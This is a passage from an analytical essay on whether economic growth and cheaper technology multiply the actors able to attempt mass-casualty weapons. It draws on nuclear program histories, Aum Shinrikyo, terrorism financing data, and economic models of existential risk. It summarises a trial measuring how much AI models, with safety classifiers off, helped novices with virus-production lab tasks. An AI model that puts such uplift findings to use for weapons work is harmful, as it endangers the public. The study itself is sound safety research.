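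Hymans also considers other explanations. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty closed off the easiest routes, but inspections and export controls became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, about twenty years after the slowdown began. Military strikes have a mixed record. Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor led Saddam Hussein to commit to a weapons project that had until then been only a vague intention. Hymans thinks poor progress usually causes leaders' commitment to fade, since France built its bomb with little enthusiasm from its leaders.

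Hymans does less to rule out self-selection. Many wealthy, well-run countries were protected by a nuclear-armed ally and had little reason to try to build a bomb. If they stayed out for that reason, the states that did try would have been less capable on average, and their record would be weak evidence of how hard the task is for a competent builder. Bad management may also delay a bomb without preventing it. Hymans cites North Korea's 2006 test, which fizzled, and its 2009 test, which did not work properly, but by 2017 the country had tested a far more powerful device.

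In 2014 R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, argued the opposite in *International Security*. He wrote that a small centrifuge program, enough to supply a few weapons, is within the means of many states, including fairly modest ones, and that they can develop it without much foreign help. In his view, export controls can slow a determined state but not stop it, and the number of nuclear powers has stayed low mainly because most governments do not want the bomb.

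Kemp and Hymans disagree about how hard it is to build a bomb, but neither thinks money keeps most states out. If Kemp is right that the technical obstacles are low, a private group that wanted a bomb would mainly have to avoid being caught. If Hymans is right, its success would depend on how well it managed skilled people. A large technology company would probably do this better than Iraq did, and a small extremist group with a domineering leader would probably do it worse.

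### Four national programs

South Africa, Pakistan, Iraq and Libya show that spending and results are only loosely connected. President F. W. de Klerk gave the South African figure when he disclosed the program in 1993.

| Country | Cost | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | about 800 million rand, or roughly $250 million at the 1993 exchange rate | 1974 to 1990, first device around 1979 | six weapons, which the government later dismantled |
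| Pakistan | no reliable total | from 1972, able to build a device by the 1980s, first tests in 1998 | a growing arsenal |
| Iraq | $1 billion (Hymans) | ten years, until the Gulf War of 1991 | no weapons-grade material |
| Libya | no reliable total | decades, abandoned in 2003 | no weapon |

The official cost of South Africa's program is about $0.6 billion in today's dollars. The true cost was higher, because the rand was stronger when the government spent most of the money. Even at $2 billion, the program would have cost about a twentieth as much as the Manhattan Project. If the cost to a state has fallen this far, the illustrative $40 billion used earlier is too high for nuclear weapons, and many more private actors can already pay than the earlier counts suggest. A private builder would still pay more than South Africa did, because a government can use its own laboratories, land and secrecy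 laws, while a private builder would have to hide the work from the government.

Iraq spent roughly $3 billion in today's dollars, more than South Africa's official figure, and never built a bomb. Hymans describes how Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, ran the program through threats and impossible deadlines. In 1987 he asked the head of one team how long a key machine would take to build. The scientist privately thought two years but said one, and Kamel gave him 45 days. The rushed machine broke on its first run. Kamel also made scientists compete by repeating one another's work, and he ordered changes of direction that wasted earlier work. By 1991 Iraq had large, well-equipped secret sites, and Hymans thinks a motivated professional staff could probably have built a bomb there within a couple of years.

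Libya is an even clearer case of a state that had the equipment but not the ability to use it. It bought everything that A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad, had to offer. But according to an American government report that Hymans quotes, Libya could not "put them together and make them work". When inspectors arrived after Muammar Qaddafi gave up the project, they found much of the equipment still in its packing crates.

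A rich actor without expertise would have trouble hiring the missing experts, because it can't easily tell an expert from an impostor. After the Second World War, Argentina's president Juan Perón recruited German-speaking scientists and put the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter in charge of his nuclear program. In 1951 Perón announced that Richter had achieved controlled fusion, but Richter had not. Hymans describes him as "part con man and part madman". Hymans also thinks the feared rush of former Soviet weapons scientists to rogue regimes was largely imaginary, because most of them preferred jobs in the West.

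### A rich sect that failed

Few private groups have had both money and a strong wish to kill on a large scale. The best documented is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. It had thousands of followers, profitable businesses and members with scientific degrees. Its attempts to make biological weapons failed, and the subway attack injured thousands and killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than its leaders had hoped to kill.

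Danzig and colleagues (2011) investigated the sect's failure in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the Center for a New American Security that drew on interviews with former senior members in prison. The sect got further with chemical weapons than with biological ones. The study emphasized tacit knowledge, which people seldom manage to write down. It also found that the sect's strict hierarchy made its programs easy to start and fund but distorted how they developed. This finding closely resembles Hymans's account of Iraq.

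According to *AI and Cheap Weapons*, Aum failed because it understood its weapons poorly, not because it lacked resources, and more technical help would have made the weapons many orders of magnitude deadlier. The diagnosis is reasonable, but the estimate is much too confident, since even three orders of magnitude would have meant more than ten thousand deaths in the subway attack. The estimate also assumes that Aum lacked only advice, but a group that misjudged its own scientists might have misjudged an AI's answers too.

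Aum is still the strongest evidence that skill, more than money, keeps such groups out. It had funds and motive, and the police did not raid its compounds until two days after the subway attack. The likeliest obstacles were therefore skill and organization, though a single case cannot separate their effects.

### Whether AI supplies the missing skill

If skill is what stopped Aum, AI could weaken that obstacle even if nobody became richer. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most important tasks) would end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. He is more worried that it would let individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction. The collection's editors give biological, chemical and radiological weapons as his examples, but not nuclear weapons, which depend far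 more on industrial facilities than on advice.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomized trial of this question so far. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and paid them to work alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Participants received no instruction in how to do the work. Their five tasks together represented the skills needed to produce a virus, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

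On the main measure, completion of the three central tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is well within what chance would produce. AI did seem to help with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. That result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, except among participants who attended nearly every session.

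Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a model they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance, to 2.62. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, so they got further even when they did not finish.

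The participants' behavior suggests why the gain was modest. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because sterile technique and the look of healthy cells are easier to show than to describe. On the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. People with AI asked for supplies sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Novices often could not recognize a wrong answer, the same trouble Perón had with Richter. People who used AI more were no more successful. Over the eight weeks, confidence in AI's usefulness fell among those who had it and rose among those who did not.

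The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the odds of success nearly two times in three, and a tripling about one time in four.

It also left out the parts of a real program that money and organization affect most, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into one project. That made the participants' work easier than Aum's, but they were hampered by working alone, being unable to study between sessions and having only eight weeks. They were also beginners, while Aum had scientifically trained members who could have questioned an AI more effectively and caught more of its mistakes. Hong and colleagues contrast their results with demonstrations in which AI sped up the work of trained researchers.

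The trial is also limited by the age of its models. Participants spent most of the study with models that were current in June 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 arrived on August 7, about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. Later models score much higher on general tests of ability, and developers have since built specialized biology systems that make fewer of the sequence errors that held participants back. No comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. Predicting from benchmarks how much newer models would help is risky, because models with excellent scores in mid-2025 gave beginners so little help at the bench. Assuming that the 2025 result still holds is just as risky, because the most visible errors were of a kind that better models can fix.

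Five people completed the central tasks with only the internet for guidance, after at most 156 hours in the laboratory. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which specialists had expected to be hard to pick up without a teacher. Some tacit knowledge is evidently less of a barrier than its reputation suggests, with or without AI. For the growth argument, this finding is more worrying than the small difference between the two groups.

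The trial tested advice to people who still had to do the work by hand. The owner of a machine that did the work itself would not need practiced hands or, perhaps, the judgment to choose among experts. Hong and colleagues warn that their estimate may not apply to AI connected to automated laboratory equipment. Skill has been hard to buy because it belongs to people, who can refuse, leave, lie or work badly for a bully. Once machines with that skill are for sale, an actor with enough money can have it, and premise 3 would describe weapons made this way better than it has described any program so far.

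## From being able to pay to making the attempt

Once an actor can pay for a state-scale weapon and can get the skill to build it, what remains is the decision to try. Premise 4 holds that at least a few able actors would decide to. The expected number of attempts a year is

E = N × p

where N is the number of able actors and p is the chance that any one of them tries in a given year.

Suppose that 50 actors can pay for a program and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting one in a given year. Together they make an average of 0.005 attempts a year, or one every 200 years. If a million actors can pay and each has a 1 in a million chance, they make an average of one attempt a year. Each actor is a hundred times less likely to try, but there are 20,000 times as many of them, so attempts are 200 times as frequent.

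Under the Pareto distribution, the relative cost would have to fall 20,000-fold for the number of actors able to pay to rise from 50 to a million if the exponent a is 1, and about 740-fold if a is 1.5. With 2% annual growth and a price that falls 10% a year, that would take 79 years if a is 1 and 53 years if a is 1.5.

### Actors with something to lose

Multiplying N by a single p assumes that willingness has nothing to do with wealth, which is unlikely. A government can seize the assets of a firm or a billionaire, but a small group may own nothing worth seizing. As costs fall and people with less to lose can afford a program, p could therefore rise. But poverty does not give anyone a motive for mass murder, and people without property can still lose their lives and liberty.

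Governments have been far more willing to build such weapons than the 1 in 10,000 figure above implies. Hymans counted seventeen dedicated nuclear weapons projects in roughly seventy years, about one every four years. If around 50 states could have paid for a project at any one time, which is only a guess, each had about a 1 in 200 chance of starting one in a given year. Those governments had ordinary motives, such as fear of a rival. Bostrom points out that a weapon can spread among states even if very few people have unusual values, because incentives like that appeal to almost anyone in power. But nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A government that tries to build a weapon is much less likely to try to kill with it than a group that wants mass death, which would build one in order to use it.

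Actors may also influence one another. Bostrom expects that after one person had destroyed a city, the idea would occur to many more. The expected number of attempts is still N × p, but the attempts would bunch together. If attempts averaged one a year but came in bursts of ten, the chance of any attempt in a given year would be about 10%, compared with 63% if everyone decided independently.

### How many people would want to

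Bostrom uses the law of large numbers to argue that there is an "apocalyptic residual" of people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He lists ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity as possible motives, and thinks each randomly chosen person has some small chance of acting on one of them. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million (one in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide) belongs to the residual and cannot be deterred even by certain capture. He offers no data for this figure, which estimates how many such people exist, not how many act each year (p).

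He also estimates that halving the residual would reduce the risk from an easily made weapon of mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization with such a weapon. If the required number is equally likely to lie in each tenfold band between one and 1,000, halving the number of willing people changes the outcome only when the required number falls within a particular twofold range. The probability of that is log 2 / log 1,000, or 10%. If the bands run up to a million, it is 5%.

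The same reasoning weakens the growth argument a little, because doubling the number of willing people who can pay would add just as little to the risk. Only many doublings would make a large difference. Reducing the residual is more useful early on, when only specialists in certain laboratories could use a new technology. Bostrom suggests screening applicants to those laboratories, which might gain several years.

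Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, considers the same danger by asking how much harm one deranged person could do. Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, a terrible crime but no threat to humanity. Nielsen expects the harm one person can do to grow as science advances. He fears "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap methods that a person of ordinary education and means could use to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows of one today, but he thinks people will probably discover some eventually, and that superhuman AI would make this happen sooner. He admits that this is an intuition, which he finds more often among physicists and chemists than among economists.

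The main difficulty with Nielsen's picture, which he raises himself, is that violence between people has declined over the past four centuries even though science has greatly increased what individuals can do. He suggests that cooperation, empathy and shared norms may have grown faster than the power to harm. In the formula, p fell while N rose. That could continue, but p would have to fall quickly to offset the growth in N. If a = 1, growth is 2% and the price falls 10% a year, the number of able actors doubles every five and a half years, so p would have to halve just as often. Even if violence had dropped a hundredfold over four centuries, it would have halved only about every sixty years.

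Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, argued in 2017 that few people want to commit mass murder, because bombings, shootings and sabotage are already easy and would otherwise happen every day in every city. European records allow a rough estimate. *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (Oftedal, 2015), a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, cites chronologies that list 123 jihadi plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, by 110 different cells. That is 5.5 cells a year among roughly 400 million people, or about one a year for every 73 million, although nearly all of those people could have afforded a simple attack.

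If a cell had three or four members on average, about one Western European in a million joined a plot over those twenty years, which is close to Bostrom's figure. The comparison is rough. The chronologies undercount people willing to kill, because they cover only one ideology and only the plots that became known. But most plotters wanted to kill dozens or hundreds of people, and someone prepared to do that might still refuse to kill millions.

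The table applies these rates to different numbers of able actors. The last column assumes that they decide independently.

| Able actors | Yearly chance that each tries | Expected attempts a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.005 | 5% |
| 50 states, at the rate of past nuclear projects | 1 in 200 | 0.25 | 92% |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 | over 99% |
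| 1 million, at the European plot rate | 1 in 73 million | 0.014 | 13% |
| 100 million, at the European plot rate | 1 in 73 million | 1.4 | over 99% |

At the European rate, a million people able to pay for a weapon would make an attempt only about once in 73 years. This low rate protects the world fairly well while a million people can afford a weapon, but very little once a hundred million can.

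### What attackers spend

Ordinary terrorist attacks cost little. Oftedal used court documents and press reports to study the 40 best-documented cells in the chronologies, those with known perpetrators, an identified target and solid evidence such as bomb materials. She estimated that three-quarters of their plots cost less than $10,000. A few cost less than $1,000, because the attackers needed only a knife or an axe. Members' own salaries and savings were the most common source of money, followed by petty crime. Half the cells paid for everything themselves, and only one in four received money from an international organization such as al-Qaeda.

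Most of these attackers could probably have spent more than they did. Four people who each saved or borrowed $10,000 would have had more than four times what most of the plots cost. A lack of money is therefore unlikely to have kept the attacks small, and higher incomes alone would probably not have made them much larger. A cheaper and deadlier weapon might have, so for attackers like these the second premise, a falling price, matters much more than the first.

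If they kept spending about $10,000, a $40 billion program would cost four million times their budget. Its price would take 144 years to fall to $10,000 at 10% a year, or 26 years at 44% a year, the average rate at which the cost of reading a human genome has fallen. A program that starts at $10 million, because it depends more on expertise than on industrial plant, would reach $10,000 in 66 years at the slower rate or 12 years at the faster one.

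These budgets may be small partly because governments watch large transfers. Oftedal found that the share of cells with outside support had fallen since 2001, and she thinks stricter financial controls after the September 11 attacks are a likely reason. Cells turned to legal income, which is harder to detect. In *Funding in Place*, Bauer and Levitt (2022) describe a similar move toward self-financed lone actors and small cells, and note that some critics now question the usual tools against terrorist financing. If attackers keep their spending low to avoid notice, their budgets understate what they could raise. Oftedal's estimates also exclude the cost of running the large organizations that backed some cells and may have trained the attackers. Aum Shinrikyo, by contrast, spent heavily on its weapons.

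### Whether destruction has become easier

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that individuals are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post responding to Bostrom's paper, he wrote that many people in technology claim small groups can do ever more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or computer hacking. He said nobody had shown him long-run figures supporting this for any of these. He also worries that extreme scenarios lead to bad policy, because it is very hard to weigh imagined disasters that call for more government against those that call for less.

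Hanson quotes two people who share his doubts about the trend. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could 2,000 years ago. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risk, plotted an index of weapons' lethality that rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. He had found no strong trend in the damage small actors do. Even with constant damage per dollar, the destruction one person could pay for would double every 35 years at 2% growth, but only if that person could do without the support team.

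A reply is that the record may look flat until someone makes the crucial discovery. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains. Fire would be almost unknown there, and a planet-wide blaze would seem absurd until the inhabitants understood a good deal of chemistry, after which one person could start one. Admiral William Leahy, an American explosives expert, said the atomic bomb would "never go off", and a chart of bomb damage up to 1944 would have been consistent with his prediction.

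This reply works better for Bostrom's sudden discovery than for the growth argument, which predicts a gradual fall in relative cost. Supporters of the growth argument should be able to show that fall, so Hanson is right to ask for evidence of it. They can point to falling prices for tools such as genome sequencing, but these are prices of inputs, not of completed weapons.

The absence of a trend in actual damage is weaker evidence than it seems, because such events are rare. If the expected number of attempts rose tenfold, from 0.005 to 0.05 a year, the chance of seeing none in the next twenty years would still be 37%. Hanson's demand is therefore fair for prices and for the number of capable actors, but a record of deaths could not settle the matter in time to be useful.

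### A bet on a million casualties

In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees and Pinker bet $400 on the question through the website Long Bets. Rees predicted that a single act of bioterror or "bioerror", an accident with the same effect as an attack, would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than December 31, 2020. People who needed hospital treatment would count as casualties, but indirect deaths would not.

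Rees repeated the worry about lone individuals from *Our Final Century* and predicted that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster. He expected regulations to work about as well as drug laws. Pinker answered that people overestimate disasters they can easily imagine and that pessimists get credit for seriousness. He also argued from history, where he could cite only two successful biological attacks. The Rajneeshee cult made 751 people ill and killed nobody, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five. A leak from the Soviet anthrax program killed another 66. The small number of past attacks is reassuring, but it doesn't refute Rees, because he expected the number of capable people to grow.

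COVID-19 then caused at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020, easily enough to meet the threshold. The dispute was over whether it came from a laboratory accident in Wuhan or from an animal. Matt Ridley, a science writer and friend of both men, reported in the *Spectator* in December 2024 that they had agreed in 2022 how to settle it. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of 11 named public health agencies had said that a lab leak was more likely than not.

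Ridley, who believes in the lab leak, expected Pinker to win through bureaucratic inertia, because the agencies did not want to take a position. Pinker put the chance of a lab leak at 0.6. In *Betting men*, a letter replying to Ridley, Pinker (2024) explained that the bet's original wording had been too vague to settle, so they had adopted a criterion from Metaculus, a forecasting site. He conceded that winning would not resolve the scientific question. Other informed people have reached different views. The blogger who wrote *Open Thread 446* (2026) on Astral Codex Ten had argued for a natural origin two years earlier and made his own bet about it.

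The bet does not test premise 4 even if COVID-19 did come from a laboratory. A leak would have been an accident among professional scientists, so it would not be evidence of how many people want to commit mass murder. Rees's prediction covered both attacks and accidents, so he could have won through either.

The period was also too short to tell a fairly dangerous world from a much safer one. Four years would pass without a million-casualty attack 81% of the time if the yearly chance of one were 5%, and 96% of the time if it were 1%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would, after four years without an attack, put the probability of the higher rate at 46%.

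## Whether richer societies choose more safety: the growth models

The hazard rate depends both on how many people attempt mass destruction and on how much a society spends on stopping them. Premise 5 is that defense and monitoring do not keep pace. The fullest reply comes from economists who model how much a society would choose to pay for its own survival. In their models, as people grow richer, they give up a larger share of their income for safety, so the hazard rate can eventually fall even though technology keeps getting more dangerous.

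### The wealth effect on safety

A standard formula for well-being, or utility, in which each extra dollar adds less than the one before, is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

where C is now consumption, not a program's price, and γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ln C. The unit of consumption is the level at which life is only just worth living, so C = 1 gives a utility of zero, the same as death.

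Suppose someone faces a 1% chance of dying this year and can pay to remove it. Counting only this year, she should pay up to the amount that leaves her with 99% of her present utility. With γ = 2, consuming 2 units gives a utility of 0.5. Keeping 99% of that, or 0.495, takes 1.98 units, so she would pay up to 1% of her consumption. A person who consumes 16 units would pay up to 13%. The table gives the share for other cases.

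| Consumption | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 8 | 1.3% | 2.1% | 6.5% |
| 16 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 13.0% |

The share rises with wealth in every column. It never passes 2% when γ is 0.5, however rich the person becomes, but climbs toward 100% when γ is 2. Trammell's point that attractive new goods could keep rich people eager to consume means, in effect, that γ may be lower than economists think.

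Some evidence supports this wealth effect on safety. Clancy notes that medicine's share of research spending has grown, as has health's share of all spending, and that the cost of complying with American health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But health spending is a weak guide to spending on protection against weapons, because a patient benefits from her own treatment, while protection against a stolen or homemade weapon covers everyone, including people who leave others to pay for it.

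### A planner who decides how much safety to buy

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies this idea to the survival of civilization. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote the first draft as a student. The equations and figures here come from the December 2024 version.

A single planner governs the world in their model. Technology, A, is also the most that society could consume. The planner chooses x, the fraction of A that people actually consume, so

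C = A·x

Society gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for measures such as pandemic detection or by banning profitable but risky activities. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β

where δ̄ is a constant. Because α is above 0, better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same. Because β is above 1, the first sacrifices do the most good. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that β is larger than α. Replacing x with C/A shows why this matters:

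δ = δ̄·A^(α−β)·C^β

If people hold consumption steady and put every gain from technology into safety, the hazard falls only if β exceeds α. With α = 1 and β = 2, for example, each doubling of technology halves the hazard. If β is no larger than α, society can avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall toward zero.

The planner weighs present consumption against the chance of losing the future. While society is poor, consumption is precious and the future is worth relatively little, so the planner sets x at 1 and the hazard rises with technology. Once society is rich enough, the planner begins to lower x, and from then on keeps the benefit of slightly higher consumption equal to the harm from the extra hazard:

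C^(1−γ) = β·δ·V

V is the value of civilization's future. If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so V does too, and the hazard δ has to fall toward zero as consumption grows. If γ is below 1, V grows as fast as the left side of the equation, and δ settles at a constant level above zero.

When γ is above 1, the hazard therefore rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this path an existential risk Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, the economist who proposed that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

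Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the path with technology growing 2% a year, γ = 1.5, α = 1 and β = 2. The simulation starts around 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers became possible, and today is year 75. In the simulation, the hazard is now about 0.1% a year, peaks at about 0.18% in year 100 and then declines, and civilization has about a 65% chance of surviving from today onward. They picked some of these values to make the picture clear, including the ones that set the date of the peak, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

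The simulation also shows how large the sacrifice would have to be. In the long run x falls by 1.2% a year, so consumption grows by only 0.8% a year while technology grows by 2%. After a century at that rate, the share consumed would be about 30% of its starting level. The hazard would still fall by only 0.4% a year, taking about 170 years to halve.

### Why faster growth can lower the total risk

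The probability that civilization survives forever is e^(−X), where X is the area under the hazard curve over all future time. If the hazard is 0.1% a year for a century and zero afterward, X is 0.1 and the chance of survival is about 90%. If the hazard stays at 0.1% a year forever, X is infinite and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

Faster growth shrinks the area under the hazard curve because society passes through each level of technology once and spends less time there. If crossing a dangerous stretch takes 50 years at an average hazard of 0.15% a year, the chance of a catastrophe in that time is 7.2%. Crossing it in 25 years at the same average hazard lowers the chance to 3.7%. The hazard climbs more steeply in the second case, so people living through it might think growth was making them less safe.

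Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a second effect. Faster growth later makes the future more valuable, so the planner protects it more strictly now. In their example, a sudden jump in technology equal to ten years of growth raises the chance of survival only modestly, from 65% to about 65.7%.

In the model, growth can also be too slow for survival. If technology stopped improving, today's hazard would continue forever. Even if technology improved by the same amount each year, society would not get rich fast enough to bring the hazard down in time under the simulation's parameter values.

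These conclusions concern the whole future. Over the next century, freezing technology at today's level is safer than growth because it avoids the peak in risk. The frozen economy would take about 400 years to accumulate as much risk as the growing economy faces in its entire future. A reader in the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* makes a related objection. If risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high, he thinks the case for speeding up probably fails, and he would prefer to raise the share spent on safety without changing growth. A higher peak lengthens the period over which a freeze is safer, but it does not make a permanent freeze safe.

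### When safety keeps its own timetable

All of this assumes that safety improves because society gets richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it doesn't. The hazard is A·x, as if α and β were both 1, but no planner chooses x. It follows a fixed schedule, (1+t)^(−2), where t is the number of years from now. Technology grows as (1+t)^k. The hazard is then (1+t)^(k−2), and the area under it is

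X = 1 / (1 − k) if k is below 1

and infinite if k is 1 or more.

| k | Total risk, X | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 or more | infinite | 0 |

Speeding up technology from k = 0.5 to k = 1.5 therefore cuts the chance of survival from 14% to zero. When k is 1.5, the hazard still falls every year, reaching a tenth of its starting level after 99 years, but it falls too slowly for the area under its curve to be finite. This schedule also fails under ordinary exponential growth. If technology grows at 2% a year, the hazard falls for about a century and then rises without limit.

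Some real safety measures probably resemble the fixed schedule more than the planner's choice. Governments need years to negotiate a treaty, train inspectors or learn to trust one another, and doubling everyone's income might not make them faster. Clancy describes a hypothetical case in biology in which better-run universities speed up the discovery of the knowledge needed for engineered viruses, while the defenses come from AI companies on their own timetable. Faster science would then lengthen the period in which attackers have the advantage.

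Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies similar reasoning to a single AI company. The company can use its computing power to make its models more capable or to learn how to make them safe, and the safety knowledge accumulates. If it develops at full speed from the start, it reaches AI that beats top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe on the way. If it first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops at full speed, the chance can fall to 8%. This holds even if safety research is only slightly more productive than the minimum at which any plan could limit both the danger and the delay.

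Gan's result is nearly the opposite of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, because in his model waiting itself produces safety. His figures come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

### When the danger comes from each new step

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model covers what they call state risk, the danger of living in a world where a technology exists. A separate danger, transition risk, comes from developing the technology. Bostrom's urn illustrates transition risk, because the harm comes from drawing a ball. If each technological step carries the same risk however quickly it follows the last, faster growth makes the danger arrive sooner but doesn't change the total risk.

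The economist Charles Jones used this assumption in a 2016 model he called "Russian roulette," in which each proportional advance in technology carries a chance of catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner report that if γ is above 1, Jones's planner eventually stops developing technology because the next advance is no longer worth the risk. Stopping removes the risk in his model because only new advances create it.

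Jones asked in a 2024 paper how much existential risk people should accept in return for the growth that AI might bring. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) reports his finding that they should accept less if they are more risk-averse (a higher γ) or already consume more and so have more to lose. Suppose that AI either makes everyone infinitely rich or kills them. Under the utility formula with γ = 2, someone who consumes 4 units should refuse the gamble if the chance of death is above 25%, and someone who consumes 16 units should refuse it above about 6%. With γ = 1, enough wealth would justify almost any risk.

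Jones makes an exception for technology that lengthens life, according to *AI acceleration*, a Faster, please! newsletter article that favors faster growth. By the same calculation, the person with 4 units should accept up to a 62% chance of death if AI also doubled lifespans.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also model a representative person deciding about very powerful AI. She would spend heavily to reduce the risk of extinction, and in some cases she would rather not develop the technology. They call current global efforts on AI safety "vastly insufficient". Like Jones's result, theirs fits the wealth effect but does not support the idea that growth is safe by default.

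Clancy compares risk with the measured benefits of science. If there is no chance that civilization ends, he finds that faster science is worth having as long as it adds less than about 0.15 percentage points to annual mortality, or roughly 12 million deaths a year worldwide. In the forecasts he trusts most, the added mortality is well below this. Those forecasts come from a tournament in which 170 people, half of them forecasters with strong records and half specialists, debated long-run risks.

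The answer is less clear once extinction is possible, and it depends more on whose forecasts are used than on anything in the economics. The specialists' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the other forecasters' do. With the specialists' figures, one version of Clancy's model implies that anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare should oppose speeding up science. Clancy leans toward the lower forecasts.

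In the December 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner focus on both kinds of risk. They criticize earlier work for treating stagnation as perfectly safe, which is wrong if any dangerous technology already exists. In the 2024 version, they concluded that people who care only about survival should "often cheer technological advances". In the 2025 abstract, they describe a growth rate that minimizes risk, which they say is typically positive and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

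Above it, faster growth reduces cumulative state risk but increases cumulative transition risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, quotes a passage of the revision explaining that faster growth raises transition risk when hurried experiments are disproportionately dangerous. For example, suppose that state risk is 0.1% a year and that annual transition risk rises with the square of the growth rate. Cumulative risk is then lowest at the growth rate where the two annual risks are equal. If transition risk is 0.001% a year at 2% growth, the two are equal at 20% growth, so explosive growth of 30% would be too fast. If they are already equal at 2%, any faster growth increases cumulative risk.

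Policy can raise the safest rate, because some safety measures protect against many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of testing wastewater for new diseases, which costs the same however many laboratories are working. The cost of safety equipment rises with the number of laboratories, since each needs its own.

### Thorstad's criticism of the "time of perils"

The astronomer Carl Sagan, the philosopher Derek Parfit and Ord all claimed, in some form, that humanity is living through a "time of perils" and that the danger will drop if it survives. The Kuznets curve supports this claim. If risk is high today and does not drop, there is probably no long future to protect. At a constant risk of 1% a year, civilization would last 100 years on average.

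The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people have mostly asserted the time of perils without giving strong reasons for it. According to *Summary*, an online digest of his paper "High risk, low reward", he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the claim but rejects that argument. He was responding to the version in *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner 2020), where inventors choose between working on consumer goods and working on safety. In that model, risk comes from consumption. Thorstad replies that the worst risks plausibly come from new technology instead, and that a richer society's willingness to consume less would then do little to reduce them.

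Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in a footnote that they believe the newer model is robust to this criticism. The model answers the objection as Thorstad stated it, because its hazard formula depends directly on technology and the planner can restrict a dangerous technology as well as consume less.

A version of the objection remains, however. In the model, A stands for both the danger of technology and the wealth of society, so danger can never get ahead of wealth. Jones's argument about weak links suggests that it could. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their result applies only when all technologies speed up together. Bringing forward only the risky ones may raise total risk.

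### Actors whom no planner controls

The growth argument concerns many actors, but these models have one planner who decides for everyone. Even governments don't behave like a single planner. A comment in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, argues that fear of conquest can lead states to spend on war and dangerous technology no matter how much their people consume.

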